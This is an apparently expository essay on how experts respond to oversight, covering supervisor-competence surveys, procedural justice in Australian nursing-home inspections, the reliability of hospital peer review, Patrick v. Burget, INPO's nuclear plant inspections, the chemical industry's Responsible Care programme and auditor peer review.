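In 2000, about 1,600 British workers rated how true it was that their supervisor could do their job if they were away, which is close to asking whether the supervisor is a technical peer. Each step on the four-point answer scale went with 0.13 points more job satisfaction on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 points from "not true at all" to "very true". The workers also rated how well the supervisor knew his own job, and each step on that rating went with about 0.3 points more satisfaction, or 0.9 over the whole scale.

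When Artz and colleagues entered both answers in the same equation, the figure for a supervisor being able to do the worker's job fell to 0.055, while the figure for the supervisor knowing his own job stayed at 0.279. Supervisors who can do one can often do the other, but when the equation separates the two, workers' satisfaction is associated mainly with the supervisor being good at supervising. A supervisor could be good at that without being the best technician on the team.

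Artz and colleagues ran a stricter test on the American data. In a pooled sample of about 27,000, workers rated their supervisor's competence and their own job satisfaction on four-point scales. Each extra point of competence went with 0.303 points more satisfaction. Cheerful people might rate both their jobs and their bosses highly, so the researchers next compared each worker's answers across different years, and the figure fell to about 0.23. When they included only people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, it fell to 0.121. They call this last figure slightly lower, though it is little more than half the previous one. It still implies a difference in satisfaction of more than a third of a point between workers who gave their supervisors the lowest and highest competence ratings.

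This last comparison is useful because the employer and the workplace stay the same while the worker's opinion of her supervisor changes. But the same worker reports both that opinion and her job satisfaction, so if her boss starts treating her with respect, she may become happier at work and also think him more competent. Whether the supervisor worked his way up in the company or founded it depends less on her mood. Among about 6,000 young American workers, having such a supervisor was associated with a difference of only 0.047 points in job satisfaction on the four-point scale. Artz and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors weren't randomly assigned and that they can't determine the direction of causation.

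Job satisfaction is also different from accepting a correction. A worker can enjoy having a capable boss and still ignore what he tells her about her filing. Since a boss also controls her tasks and perhaps her pay, the surveys suggest that technical knowledge makes administrative control easier to tolerate, but they are weaker evidence about a reviewer who has the knowledge without managerial authority.

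### A fair hearing

The biosafety officers might have kept their rule about doors if researchers had been able to argue with them about it. Psychologists who study procedural justice would expect this, because they hold that people judge an authority largely by how it reaches decisions, and that a fair process can lead them to accept an outcome they dislike. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides judgements of fairness into the quality of decision making, which includes having a voice and facing a neutral decision maker, and personal treatment, which includes trust and respect.

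Most early research on procedural justice concerned individuals' dealings with police and courts. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested the idea on organisations, using government inspections of Australian nursing homes. Teams of at least two inspectors, including a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it against 31 standards of care. They then discussed their ratings with the staff and sometimes came back for more evidence.

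Inspectors visited 410 nursing homes over two years and returned to 341 of them, mostly after 18 to 20 months. After the second visit, Makkai and Braithwaite sent a questionnaire to the directors of nursing who had been in charge throughout, and 83% replied. The directors rated the inspectors' consistency, impartiality and respect for directors' rights. They also rated how easily they could get a mistake corrected and how much control they had over the process. The researchers defined control as whether the inspectors had let the director give her point of view and whether anything she said had influenced them.

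A combined score for these five aspects of fairness correlated at 0.54 with the directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme. The ratings their homes received had little correlation with satisfaction (0.01 for the first inspection and 0.15 for the second). Directors who thought the process fair therefore tended to approve of it whether or not their home had done well. As in the study of bosses, though, the same people reported both fairness and satisfaction, here on the same questionnaire.

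Fairness was a much weaker predictor of whether the homes improved. Makkai and Braithwaite analysed 192 homes, allowing for each home's first result. One extra point of perceived fairness, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with meeting 0.15 more of the 31 standards, with a standard error of 0.20. The true effect could easily be zero, though a modest benefit is also possible. Fear of punishment didn't predict improvement either, but praise did. Homes met about one and a half more standards for each standard deviation increase in how often inspectors said they used praise.

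Control was the only individual aspect of fairness significantly associated with improvement. Testing several aspects one at a time raises the chance that one will appear significant by luck, but the researchers had expected control to matter. They also consider the possibility that directors with more influence over the inspectors simply talked them into better ratings. Against this, they point out that independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.93 and 0.96. From observing 58 inspections, they also came to believe that being heard made managers more willing to comply.

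Directors' ratings of the inspection team's politeness had a correlation of only 0.17 with their view of whether inspectors respected their rights, and didn't predict improvement. That gives some reason to doubt that the careful manners in Boyd's recordings could make a doctor accept an insurer's decision if she believed that nothing she said would change it. In Kleinman and colleagues' sample, what doctors said usually did seem to change the decision, since all 96 operations had failed the first screen and most were approved after the call.

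Resentment can also hurt people who never meet the inspector. The head of a US nursing-home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will take the money from the residents' food budget and blame the bureaucrats. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) found that homes in the Australian study improved more where there was perceived trust between inspectors and managers. But inspectors were also more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so trust may partly have reflected how good the homes already were.

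Fair procedure may have no effect without some personal contact. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked business professionals how they would behave in invented situations whose details varied. Fairness and legitimacy made a difference only when managers had direct contact with the regulators. The cases were imaginary, but the answers fit what happened at Eastern, where researchers could argue with a health physicist most weeks and with a biosafety officer about once a year.

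### Separating competence, employer, presence and fairness

Experts may accept one reviewer and resist another because of what the reviewers know, who employs them, how often they are present, or whether they give the experts a fair hearing. A study can isolate the effect of one of these features only if that feature varies while the other three stay the same.

| Evidence | Competence | Employer | Presence | Fair procedure |
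|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA survey | Varies, in the doctors' opinion | Insurer throughout | Telephone only | Not measured |
| Huising | Equal credentials, unequal knowledge of laboratories | University throughout | Varies | Varies along with presence |
| Artz and colleagues, same job and workplace | Varies, in the worker's opinion | Same throughout | Not measured | Not measured |
| Makkai and Braithwaite | A trained nurse on every team | Government throughout | Similar visits to every home | Varies, in the director's opinion |

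Fair procedure is the explanation that the evidence best separates from the others. The Australian inspectors all worked for the government, every team included a nurse, and the visits were much alike, so differences in perceived fairness probably don't reflect differences in those features. The result is clear for satisfaction but weak for conduct, apart from the association with control. Since every team included a nurse, the study can't show whether having nurses on the teams led directors to accept the inspectors.

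The evidence partly separates competence from other possible reasons for accepting a reviewer. Artz and colleagues' strictest comparison holds the employer constant but doesn't separate competence from fair treatment. Huising shows that experts can respond very differently to two groups with the same credentials. The health physicists she studied had presence, local knowledge, a record of favours and a habit of listening, so the effects of these are hard to separate. Presence may have helped only by making the other three possible. If so, an overseer would gain nothing from turning up every week without learning or listening.

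Physicians often distrust insurers' reviewers, but these studies can't confirm that the insurer's money is the reason, because none of them varies the reviewer's employer. Other possible reasons are that the reviewer may work in a different specialty, has never seen the patient, and may be using criteria the doctor had no part in choosing. A fair test would have the same specialists do the same kind of review, sometimes for the insurer and sometimes for an independent body, with identical criteria and fees. If doctors accepted the independent body's decisions more readily, the employer would be the most likely reason.

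## Do peers judge each other strictly and fairly?

Surgeons think much better of review by hospital colleagues than physicians think of insurers' telephone reviews. The American College of Surgeons surveyed its Board of Governors in 2020, and 272 of the 282 governors answered. Of these, 83% believed the surgeons involved in peer review had adequate surgical expertise (Welsh, Kirby and colleagues, 2021, *2020 ACS Governors survey*). Few physicians in the AMA's survey thought as well of insurers' reviewers. The questions differed, and the governors are senior surgeons who have probably served on review committees more often than they have been reviewed by them. But experts do seem largely to accept hospital peer review, so it is a good test of whether oversight they accept also protects patients.

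### How a case reaches a verdict

*Code S*, a paper on redesigning peer review, describes how a 439-bed hospital in Moreno Valley, California, chooses cases for review. The hospital reviews patient deaths, unexpected bad outcomes, incident reports and failures on quality measures. It also routinely reviews doctors when their credentials come up for renewal.

One physician usually reads the patient's record first. *Use of Physician Concerns and Patient Complaints as Quality Assurance Markers* describes this process in an emergency department, where any practitioner can flag a case with one click. A physician who took no part in the patient's care then rates the case on an eight-point scale. Cases rated four or higher, meaning at least a moderate error that could have compromised care, go to a committee of 20 emergency physicians and nurses, who decide whether an error occurred.

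*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* describes a hospital programme in which a concern about one doctor's performance can lead to a more formal process. The doctor's supervisor and medical staff leaders first decide whether to go ahead. If they do, they form a committee that includes peers who know the subject. The committee meets at least three times, to examine the concerns, hear the doctor's account and decide what to do. Some members then discuss the recommendations with the doctor.

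The committee can do more than Goss's clinic director, who could only advise on patient care. *Peer Review Committees and State Licensing Boards* (2012) lists penalties ranging from a letter of concern to expulsion, including probation, limits on practice and suspension. A committee can also require the doctor to have supervision, further training or medical treatment, even if no patient was harmed. Hospitals must report suspensions and expulsions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that makes it harder for a doctor to start over in another state.

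### Silence about colleagues

A committee can't review a doctor whom nobody reports. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2009 survey of US physicians in seven specialties. Of those eligible, 1,891 (64%) replied. Among the respondents, 64% completely agreed that physicians should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague.

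About 17% of the physicians (309 people) had personally known of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice within the past three years. Of these, 67% had reported the most recent case, so about a third had not. The researchers also asked all 309 why they had ever failed to report a colleague during that time:

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of it | 19% |
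| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be punished too harshly | 9% |

The true rate of silence is probably higher, because physicians were counted only if they admitted to it. But nobody checked whether the colleagues really were unfit to practise. Some physicians may have mistaken a difference of opinion about a diagnosis for incompetence, and some who stayed silent may have been right that someone else was dealing with the problem.

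Reporting also varied with the physician's position. Among physicians who knew of an unfit colleague, 76% of those in hospitals reported the most recent case, compared with 44% of those in practices of one or two doctors. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report, or may fear losing the referrals they depend on. Among graduates of foreign medical schools, 45% reported, compared with 73% of graduates of US schools. The small-practice figure comes from only 63 physicians, but the pattern fits a fear of retaliation among the physicians it would hurt most.

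*Would You Report an Impaired Physician?* (Reese, 2018) cites a survey by the medical news site Medscape in which four out of five physicians said they would report an impaired colleague. Those physicians were predicting what they would do, whereas respondents to the earlier survey were describing what they had done.

Even when a bad record does reach reviewers, they may pass it. Rubin (1992) checked the work of a Medicare peer review organisation, one of the successors to the local bodies that Scott studied. The organisation passed 95% of the records that the researchers judged standard or better, but caught only 11% of those they judged below standard. Of every 100 substandard records, the initial screen let through 67, and the organisation found fault with only 11 of the 33 left for closer review.

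Those 22 missed records may look like leniency. They may also reflect honest disagreement, because the researchers were making judgements about quality too.

### When two physicians read the same record

Imagine that two surgeons separately read the same 100 records and each finds 20 of them substandard:

| | Second surgeon: acceptable | Second surgeon: substandard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surgeon: acceptable | 68 | 12 | 80 |
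| First surgeon: substandard | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 76 records, which sounds respectable. But if each had picked 20 records at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because both pass most of what they read. The usual statistic, kappa, measures how far they improve on chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

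A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Someone who passed all 100 records without opening them would agree with each surgeon on 80 of them, which is more often than the surgeons agree with each other.

Peer reviewers of medical care often disagree about its quality. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) put most published estimates of reliability for judgements of overall quality between 0.2 and 0.3, though two studies reached 0.5. Other researchers cite earlier work on the same problem, including a 1992 article by R. L. Goldman (not the philosopher of expertise).

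How well reviewers agree depends on the question. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that reviewers who read the records of patients who had died agreed well on whether medical care had caused harm, but only fairly on whether anyone could have prevented it. Preventability is harder to judge because it depends on what would have happened under different treatment. Hofer and colleagues found a single review moderately reliable for conditions with well-developed, evidence-based standards of care.

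For *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated the preventability of each of 480 deaths on a scale from 0 to 100. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14 out of a maximum of 1. The study reports 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, although the formula usually used for averaging independent ratings would give only about 0.39. Four out of five ratings were zero, and reliability statistics tend to be low when nearly every case looks alike, even if reviewers are careful.

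Anaesthetists did better in *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps*. They agreed more than chance would predict on whether care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error, and their experience and type of practice made no apparent difference. The probability that they agreed by chance was very small, which rules out pure guesswork but doesn't show that they agreed closely.

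Two panels can also arrive at similar totals while disagreeing about individual patients. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer (2001) had physicians judge whether hospital deaths were preventable and estimated that about 6% were, before considering how long the patients would otherwise have lived. A critic in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), pointed out that this was remarkably close to the 8% in the earlier Medical Practice Study. But the two imaginary surgeons both arrived at exactly 20% while agreeing on only eight of the records they faulted. Matching totals can help estimate the national toll of medical error, but they are of little use to a doctor whose case is under review.

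The same critic suspected that some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that medicine was safer than the headlines suggested. If so, those reviewers shared an interest, and checking whether they agreed would not have revealed it.

Low agreement between reviewers weakens the authority of their verdicts. If the first imaginary surgeon faults a colleague's care, the colleague can reply that the second would probably have cleared her, since he passed 12 of the 20 records that the first one faulted. At least one of them is wrong in each of their 24 disagreements. Under Raz's thesis, she has reason to follow a reviewer only if he is more likely than she is to be right, which is hard to believe when the verdict depends so heavily on who read the file. The objection is weaker against advice, because she can check it for herself, but it is serious when a committee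 wants to suspend her.

Hospitals' committees differ as much as individual reviewers do. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (Ryder, Carey and colleagues, 2022) compared 136 US veterans' hospitals, which train reviewers and use a standard process. In 2019, the share of reviews concluding that the most experienced and competent clinicians might or would have managed the case differently ranged from 3.5% at one hospital to nearly 70% at another.

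The best predictor of the share of cases a hospital's committee criticised was its share the year before, which explained about 35% of the variation. Five of six measures of hospital quality had no significant relationship with that share. On the sixth, a measure of inpatient care, hospitals with higher shares did slightly better. Some committees may simply be consistently stricter than others. Hospitals may also send different kinds of cases to review, and the quality measures describe whole hospitals while the verdicts concern individual clinicians. The study therefore doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong, but knowing that a hospital's committee criticised 5% of cases rather than 60% would tell a patient very little about the hospital's care.

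State licensing boards do seem to identify doctors with lasting problems. *Peer Review Committees and State Licensing Boards* cites an analysis in which 20% of doctors with a medium or severe sanction between 1994 and 1998 received another between 1999 and 2002, compared with less than 1% of doctors with no sanction in the earlier period. Boards may watch disciplined doctors more closely, which would explain part of this gap but probably not all of it.

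### Patrick v. Burget

Astoria, Oregon, had about 10,000 people and one hospital. Partners and employees of the Astoria Clinic, a private practice, made up most of the hospital's medical staff. Timothy Patrick, a general and vascular surgeon, began working for the clinic in 1972. A year later he turned down a partnership and set up a competing practice.

The U.S. Supreme Court described what followed in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). Clinic doctors referred almost no patients to Patrick, even when the clinic had no general surgeon, sending some patients to surgeons 50 miles away instead. They often refused to consult on his cases, and the clinic's surgeons refused to cover for him. They also criticised him for failing to get consultations and cover.

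In 1979 a clinic partner complained that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. The complaint reached the state's Board of Medical Examiners, where another clinic partner chaired the investigation and drafted a letter of reprimand. The board withdrew the letter after Patrick went to court. Two years later, a clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to practise there, and after the review its executive committee recommended ending it. The partner who had made the first complaint chaired the five-member panel that heard Patrick's defence. Patrick asked the members to testify about any personal bias against him, but they refused. He resigned before they reached a decision.

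Patrick sued the partners under federal antitrust law. The judge told the jury that it could find for him only if the partners had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. The jury found for Patrick and awarded $650,000, which the court tripled as the law required. An appeals court agreed that substantial evidence showed bad faith, but held that the state's supervision of peer review protected the partners from antitrust claims. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because no one had shown that any Oregon official had the power to review peer reviewers' decisions and overturn bad ones. The partners argued that the threat of lawsuits would frighten doctors away from peer review, and the Court replied that this argument was one to make to Congress.

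None of this settled whether Patrick was a safe surgeon. A competitor's criticism can be correct, and an unattended patient is a good reason for a review. But if the panel would have condemned him whether or not his care was poor, the people of Astoria could not learn from its verdict whether he was safe.

Congress had already addressed the fear of lawsuits in the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. The Act shields reviewers from civil damages, even if their judgment is wrong, as long as they meet four conditions. They must reasonably believe that their action furthers good care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts justify the action. LSU Law's *Law and the Physician* (1993), a legal guide for doctors, says this immunity answered the worry that Patrick's victory would cripple peer review.

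The protection makes honest reviewers less afraid of an angry colleague's lawsuit, but it also makes it harder for a doctor to win damages from reviewers who acted out of rivalry but followed the steps. In the 2020 survey of surgeons, 36% of the governors and 45% of the leaders of the College's association for surgeons under 45 thought peer review was not free of bias. About 12% of the governors said that doctors under investigation seldom or never got due process. These are impressions rather than proven abuses, though the respondents mostly trusted the reviewers' surgical expertise.

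### Finding a peer with nothing at stake

The Act also bars a doctor's direct economic competitors from serving as hearing officers or panel members. LSU Law observes that in most communities, doctors in the same specialty are either in business together or in competition, so the rule seems to exclude the traditional committee of local specialists. A surgeon at the same hospital knows the operation, the equipment and the usual patients, but he may also depend on the colleague under review for referrals or want the referrals she gets. Friendship pushes reviewers toward leniency and rivalry pushes them toward harshness, so a hospital can't correct for both by telling reviewers to be stricter.

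Hospitals can bring in specialists from elsewhere. Welsh and colleagues mention a large Ohio hospital that has a partner hospital in another state do its reviews. For the English study *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, researchers trained 67 experienced doctors and sent them only to hospital trusts with which they had no previous connection. The doctors worked on site, so they could ask for missing laboratory reports. This gave them some of the local information that a distant reader would lack, but not a colleague's knowledge of how a ward runs under pressure.

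Some evidence suggests that outside review helps patients. *The German Quality Network Sepsis* describes a scheme of about 400 hospitals in which doctors from other hospitals review cases, and cites evidence linking the reviews to lower mortality from heart failure and pneumonia. This is stronger evidence than most studies of peer review offer, but hospitals that join such schemes may be improving for other reasons. An outside reviewer is also still only one person interpreting an ambiguous record. Rubin recommended better training, a structured method and more physicians per record, which address disagreement between reviewers more directly than bringing in a reviewer from another hospital does.

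Blinding means hiding information that could sway the reviewer. Hiding the doctor's name would guard against friendship and rivalry, but in a town like Astoria the reviewer could probably guess it. Hiding the outcome addresses a different bias. Ryder and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' ratings depend heavily on how the patient fared, even when the question is whether the care was sound. But someone would have to edit the record so that it stops before the outcome, and might leave out something important. A committee also can't hear a doctor's defence without learning who she is. It could first have someone review the record without her name, then hold the hearing. Members would then at least have to explain any disagreement with the first opinion.

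Lay members come from outside the profession and don't share its interest in looking good. The UK's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, began as a body of doctors and gradually gained lay members. A reform in 2009 gave lay people half of the 24 seats on its governing council and ended the election of medical members by other doctors. This gave doctors less control over the regulator, but the number of lay seats is not evidence that its decisions became more accurate. The council sets policy and oversees the organisation, which is different from deciding whether a particular surgeon should have operated.

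Lay people on a panel will usually have to rely on the doctors to judge the medicine. But they can judge whether the panel gave the accused a proper hearing, whether it addressed the defence in its reasons, and whether its members have something to gain. A lay member in Astoria would have struggled to tell whether Patrick's surgery met the hospital's standards, but could have asked why the other members wouldn't answer questions about their bias.

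## When does an industry's policing by its own experts work, and who believes it?

The partners of the Astoria Clinic had little to lose if Timothy Patrick was a bad surgeon, and they could expect more patients if he left town. In some industries, companies have a lot to lose from one another's mistakes, because an accident at one can ruin the others. American reactor owners learned this in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation through which they inspect one another's plants.

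### How reactor operators inspect one another

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes inspections in which a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. Some are INPO staff, and others are reactor operators and specialists on loan from other power companies. In 2006 the companies lent more than 600 people for short assignments. The team watches control-room crews work in a simulator, examines maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection, and judges how seriously managers take safety. It compares its findings with standards that INPO writes with the industry's help and that often exceed federal rules.

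The borrowed operators run reactors themselves, so they know the work. They are also employed by a different company from the one they inspect, unlike the aircraft makers' engineers who approve their employer's designs on the regulator's behalf. But they know that people from a plant they criticise may one day inspect their own.

At the end of the visit, INPO privately gives the company's chief executive a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a much smaller margin of safety). The company also receives a written report and must say how it will correct each weakness, and the next team checks whether it did. Members keep the reports confidential, though INPO encourages plants to let the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), read them on site. The industry's collective insurer also reads them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, an account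 of INPO's testimony to a presidential commission in 2010, says the rating affects what a plant pays for insurance.

Chief executives also answer to each other. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that they had to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants told the rest about their problems and how they planned to solve them. If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and then suspend its membership, which would make insurance hard to obtain. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. But according to the testimony, in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

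Wallace (2011), a former power-company executive, recalls in the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that some member companies challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority. INPO seems to have won compliance partly by making refusal expensive, whereas Huising's health physicists won it by doing favours and listening sympathetically.

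### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), based on well over a hundred interviews, attributes INPO's influence to the risk that reactor owners shared. A company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose its business after an accident at someone else's, because the public and the government would turn against nuclear power as a whole. The best operators therefore had a reason to find out what the worst were doing and make them stop. Michael Morris, the chairman of a company with two reactors, told Claims Journal that the industry knew "we sink or swim together".

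Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, makes plant owners insurers of one another. He also thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

When members of a profession share a reputation, they can be tempted to hide bad work as well as to correct it. Hiding it works less well for reactor owners, because a corroded pipe can cause an accident whether or not anyone knows about it.

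A shared fate doesn't guarantee that companies will police themselves, though. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry rather than on individual companies. Each company is then tempted to leave the work to the others.

Suppose one company could make a $3 million repair that would spare its industry $100 million in expected losses, spread equally among the companies. In an industry of 27 companies, the number of members INPO had in 2007, the company would save $3.7 million and have reason to make the repair. In an industry of 160, it would save only about $0.6 million and do better not to make the repair, although the other 159 would all want it to. Real companies differ in size and bear more of the loss from their own accidents, but a large group is still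 more likely to need some way of forcing its members to act.

INPO could put pressure on executives through the insurer, the meeting of chief executives and, ultimately, the NRC. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice chose to show its own assessment to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A chief executive who ignored INPO therefore had to consider that it might tell the NRC.

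### How much of the improvement can INPO claim?

In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63% of its potential output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and their accident rate had each fallen to about a seventh of the earlier level. Later industry accounts differ slightly, with seven shutdowns a year in the 1980s and a sixfold fall in radiation exposure.

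Every US operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Researchers have to estimate INPO's share of the improvement by looking at what else changed.

The NRC also became stricter at about the same time. According to a history published by the American Nuclear Society, the NRC had long believed that it should regulate power plants and leave oversight of the people who ran them to their employers. Three Mile Island and later mishaps at other plants led it to examine management as well, and behavioural experts joined its review teams. Plants therefore faced two stricter overseers, one of which had the legal power to close them.

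Owners also gained financial reasons to run their reactors more. Under traditional regulation, power companies recovered their costs and earned a return on their plants whether or not the plants ran well (Davis and Wolfram 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). States began to change this in the 1980s, and by the end of 1990 some form of incentive scheme covered 60 reactors. From 1999 to 2007, power companies sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, who earned money only from the electricity they sold.

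In the published version of their study, Davis and Wolfram associate deregulation and consolidation with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. The companies sold just under half the reactors, so a 10% gain there would raise the overall average by a little under 5%. That is about 4 percentage points of the 28-point rise from 63% to 91%. INPO, the NRC, the earlier incentive schemes and the operators' growing experience would together have to account for the other 24.

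A plant that runs more also isn't necessarily safer. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only three-eighths of an inch of metal cladding to hold back the cooling water. Public Citizen, a campaign group, blames mismanagement by the owner and lax oversight by the NRC for letting the damage go unnoticed for years. INPO's regular inspections hadn't stopped it either. INPO then sent recommendations to every US plant and checked that they carried them out. In 2005 it based its standards on a set of principles for safety culture, meaning the values and behaviour that put nuclear safety ahead of everything else.

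Outsiders have little evidence for judging that part of INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), another group critical of the industry, says the NRC doesn't directly assess safety culture at nuclear plants and leaves this to their owners. INPO reports that it had given no plant a 5 for more than a decade, and that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed about the same while its standards rose. Someone who can't read the reports can't tell whether the standards rose or the graders became more lenient.

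The shutdowns and delayed start-ups are probably the best evidence that INPO had some effect of its own. They cost the owners money, so they are harder to dismiss as politeness than favourable survey remarks, but the account of them comes from INPO's leaders. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, thought INPO had been a great success as a complement to government regulation, but not as a substitute for it.

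### Responsible Care

American chemical companies also shared a reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

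In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no minimum amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which Patrick used against his reviewers, was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

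King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions. Companies might improve even without formal penalties, because laggards would feel embarrassed before their peers, adopt new values or learn better methods at the association's many workshops. Alternatively, some companies might join for the reputation and make little effort, since nobody would find out.

They tested these predictions with the toxic release reports that US law requires from factories. The data covered 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

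King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they are. They took the weights from the amounts that trigger emergency rules after a spill, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then had to allow for the fact that big factories release more than small ones and that some branches of the industry are dirtier than others. For each branch in each year, they estimated

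expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

where size is the number of employees and a, b and c are the values that best fit that branch and year. A facility's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, put on a standard scale. A company's score is the average over its facilities, with larger facilities counting for more. If the score falls from one year to the next, the company has improved compared with similar producers.

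Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members. That doesn't discredit the programme, since dirty companies had the most to learn from it. But King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In their main comparison, which controlled for starting emissions, size and other factors, members improved more slowly.

A further analysis compared each company with itself over time and found no statistically significant difference. It rested on less evidence, because only companies that joined or left during the period could show an effect. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up members' emission reductions, but only weak reason to think it slowed them. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, and the data don't cover accidents or how customers handle chemicals.

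Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during these years, but that total alone doesn't show whether Responsible Care contributed. King and Lenox found that after 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. They suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

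Membership could also mislead the people it was meant to reassure. King and Lenox describe a possible "smoke screen", in which shared membership makes clean and dirty companies look alike. People living near a chemical plant might have trusted it because it was a member, but the members included a disproportionate share of heavy polluters. By the time the study appeared, some industry leaders had publicly admitted disappointment, and the programme was moving towards third-party verification.

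### Auditors who chose their reviewers

Audit firms check the accounts that companies present to investors, and reviewers in turn check the audit firms. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, surveys 47 studies of how the United States has organised these checks on audit firms. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up voluntary peer review in 1977, after a series of corporate frauds and threats from Congress. Its members voted to make review compulsory in 1988, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, threatened to start its own inspections.

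At least every three years, a reviewer examined a sample of an audit firm's audits and its system of quality control, then gave a clean, modified or adverse opinion. The firm could ask the Institute to assemble a review team, but in more than 90% of cases it chose another audit firm to do the review.

Some clients seem to have paid attention to the verdicts. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones. They concluded that the opinions gave clients credible information about differences in quality. But clients may have seen for themselves that a firm's work was poor and left for that reason. Public companies' audit committees recommend which auditor to hire, yet almost two-thirds of those in a survey that Löhlein cites said they hadn't considered peer review reports.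 The two findings are compatible if a minority of clients paid attention.

The verdicts did contain some information. One study in Löhlein's review linked the number of weaknesses peer reviewers identified to later lawsuits and malpractice claims against the firm. Others found that reviewed firms received fewer SEC sanctions than unreviewed firms and that their clients' accounts complied better with accounting rules, although another found no compliance benefit.

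Letting firms choose their reviewers weakened the system. According to Löhlein, Anantharaman's *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (2012) found that firms that chose their own reviewer received more favourable opinions than firms whose team the Institute had put together. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad opinion. Anantharaman, as well as Hilary and Lennox, also found that reviewers judged nearby competitors more harshly. Surgeons had the same trouble with friends and rivals, but auditors could usually choose a friend as their reviewer.

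Firms could also influence the evidence that reviewers saw. In a survey by Russell and Armitage (2006), almost half of respondents said they had worked on the selected audit files before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which audit the reviewer would see.

Clients could learn a good deal from a lenient reviewer's rare critical opinion, but almost nothing from a clean one. Suppose reviewers criticise 20% of weak firms and 2% of sound ones. A critical opinion is then ten times as likely for a weak firm as for a sound one. A clean opinion goes to 80% of weak firms and 98% of sound ones, so it is only about 1.2 times as likely for a sound firm.

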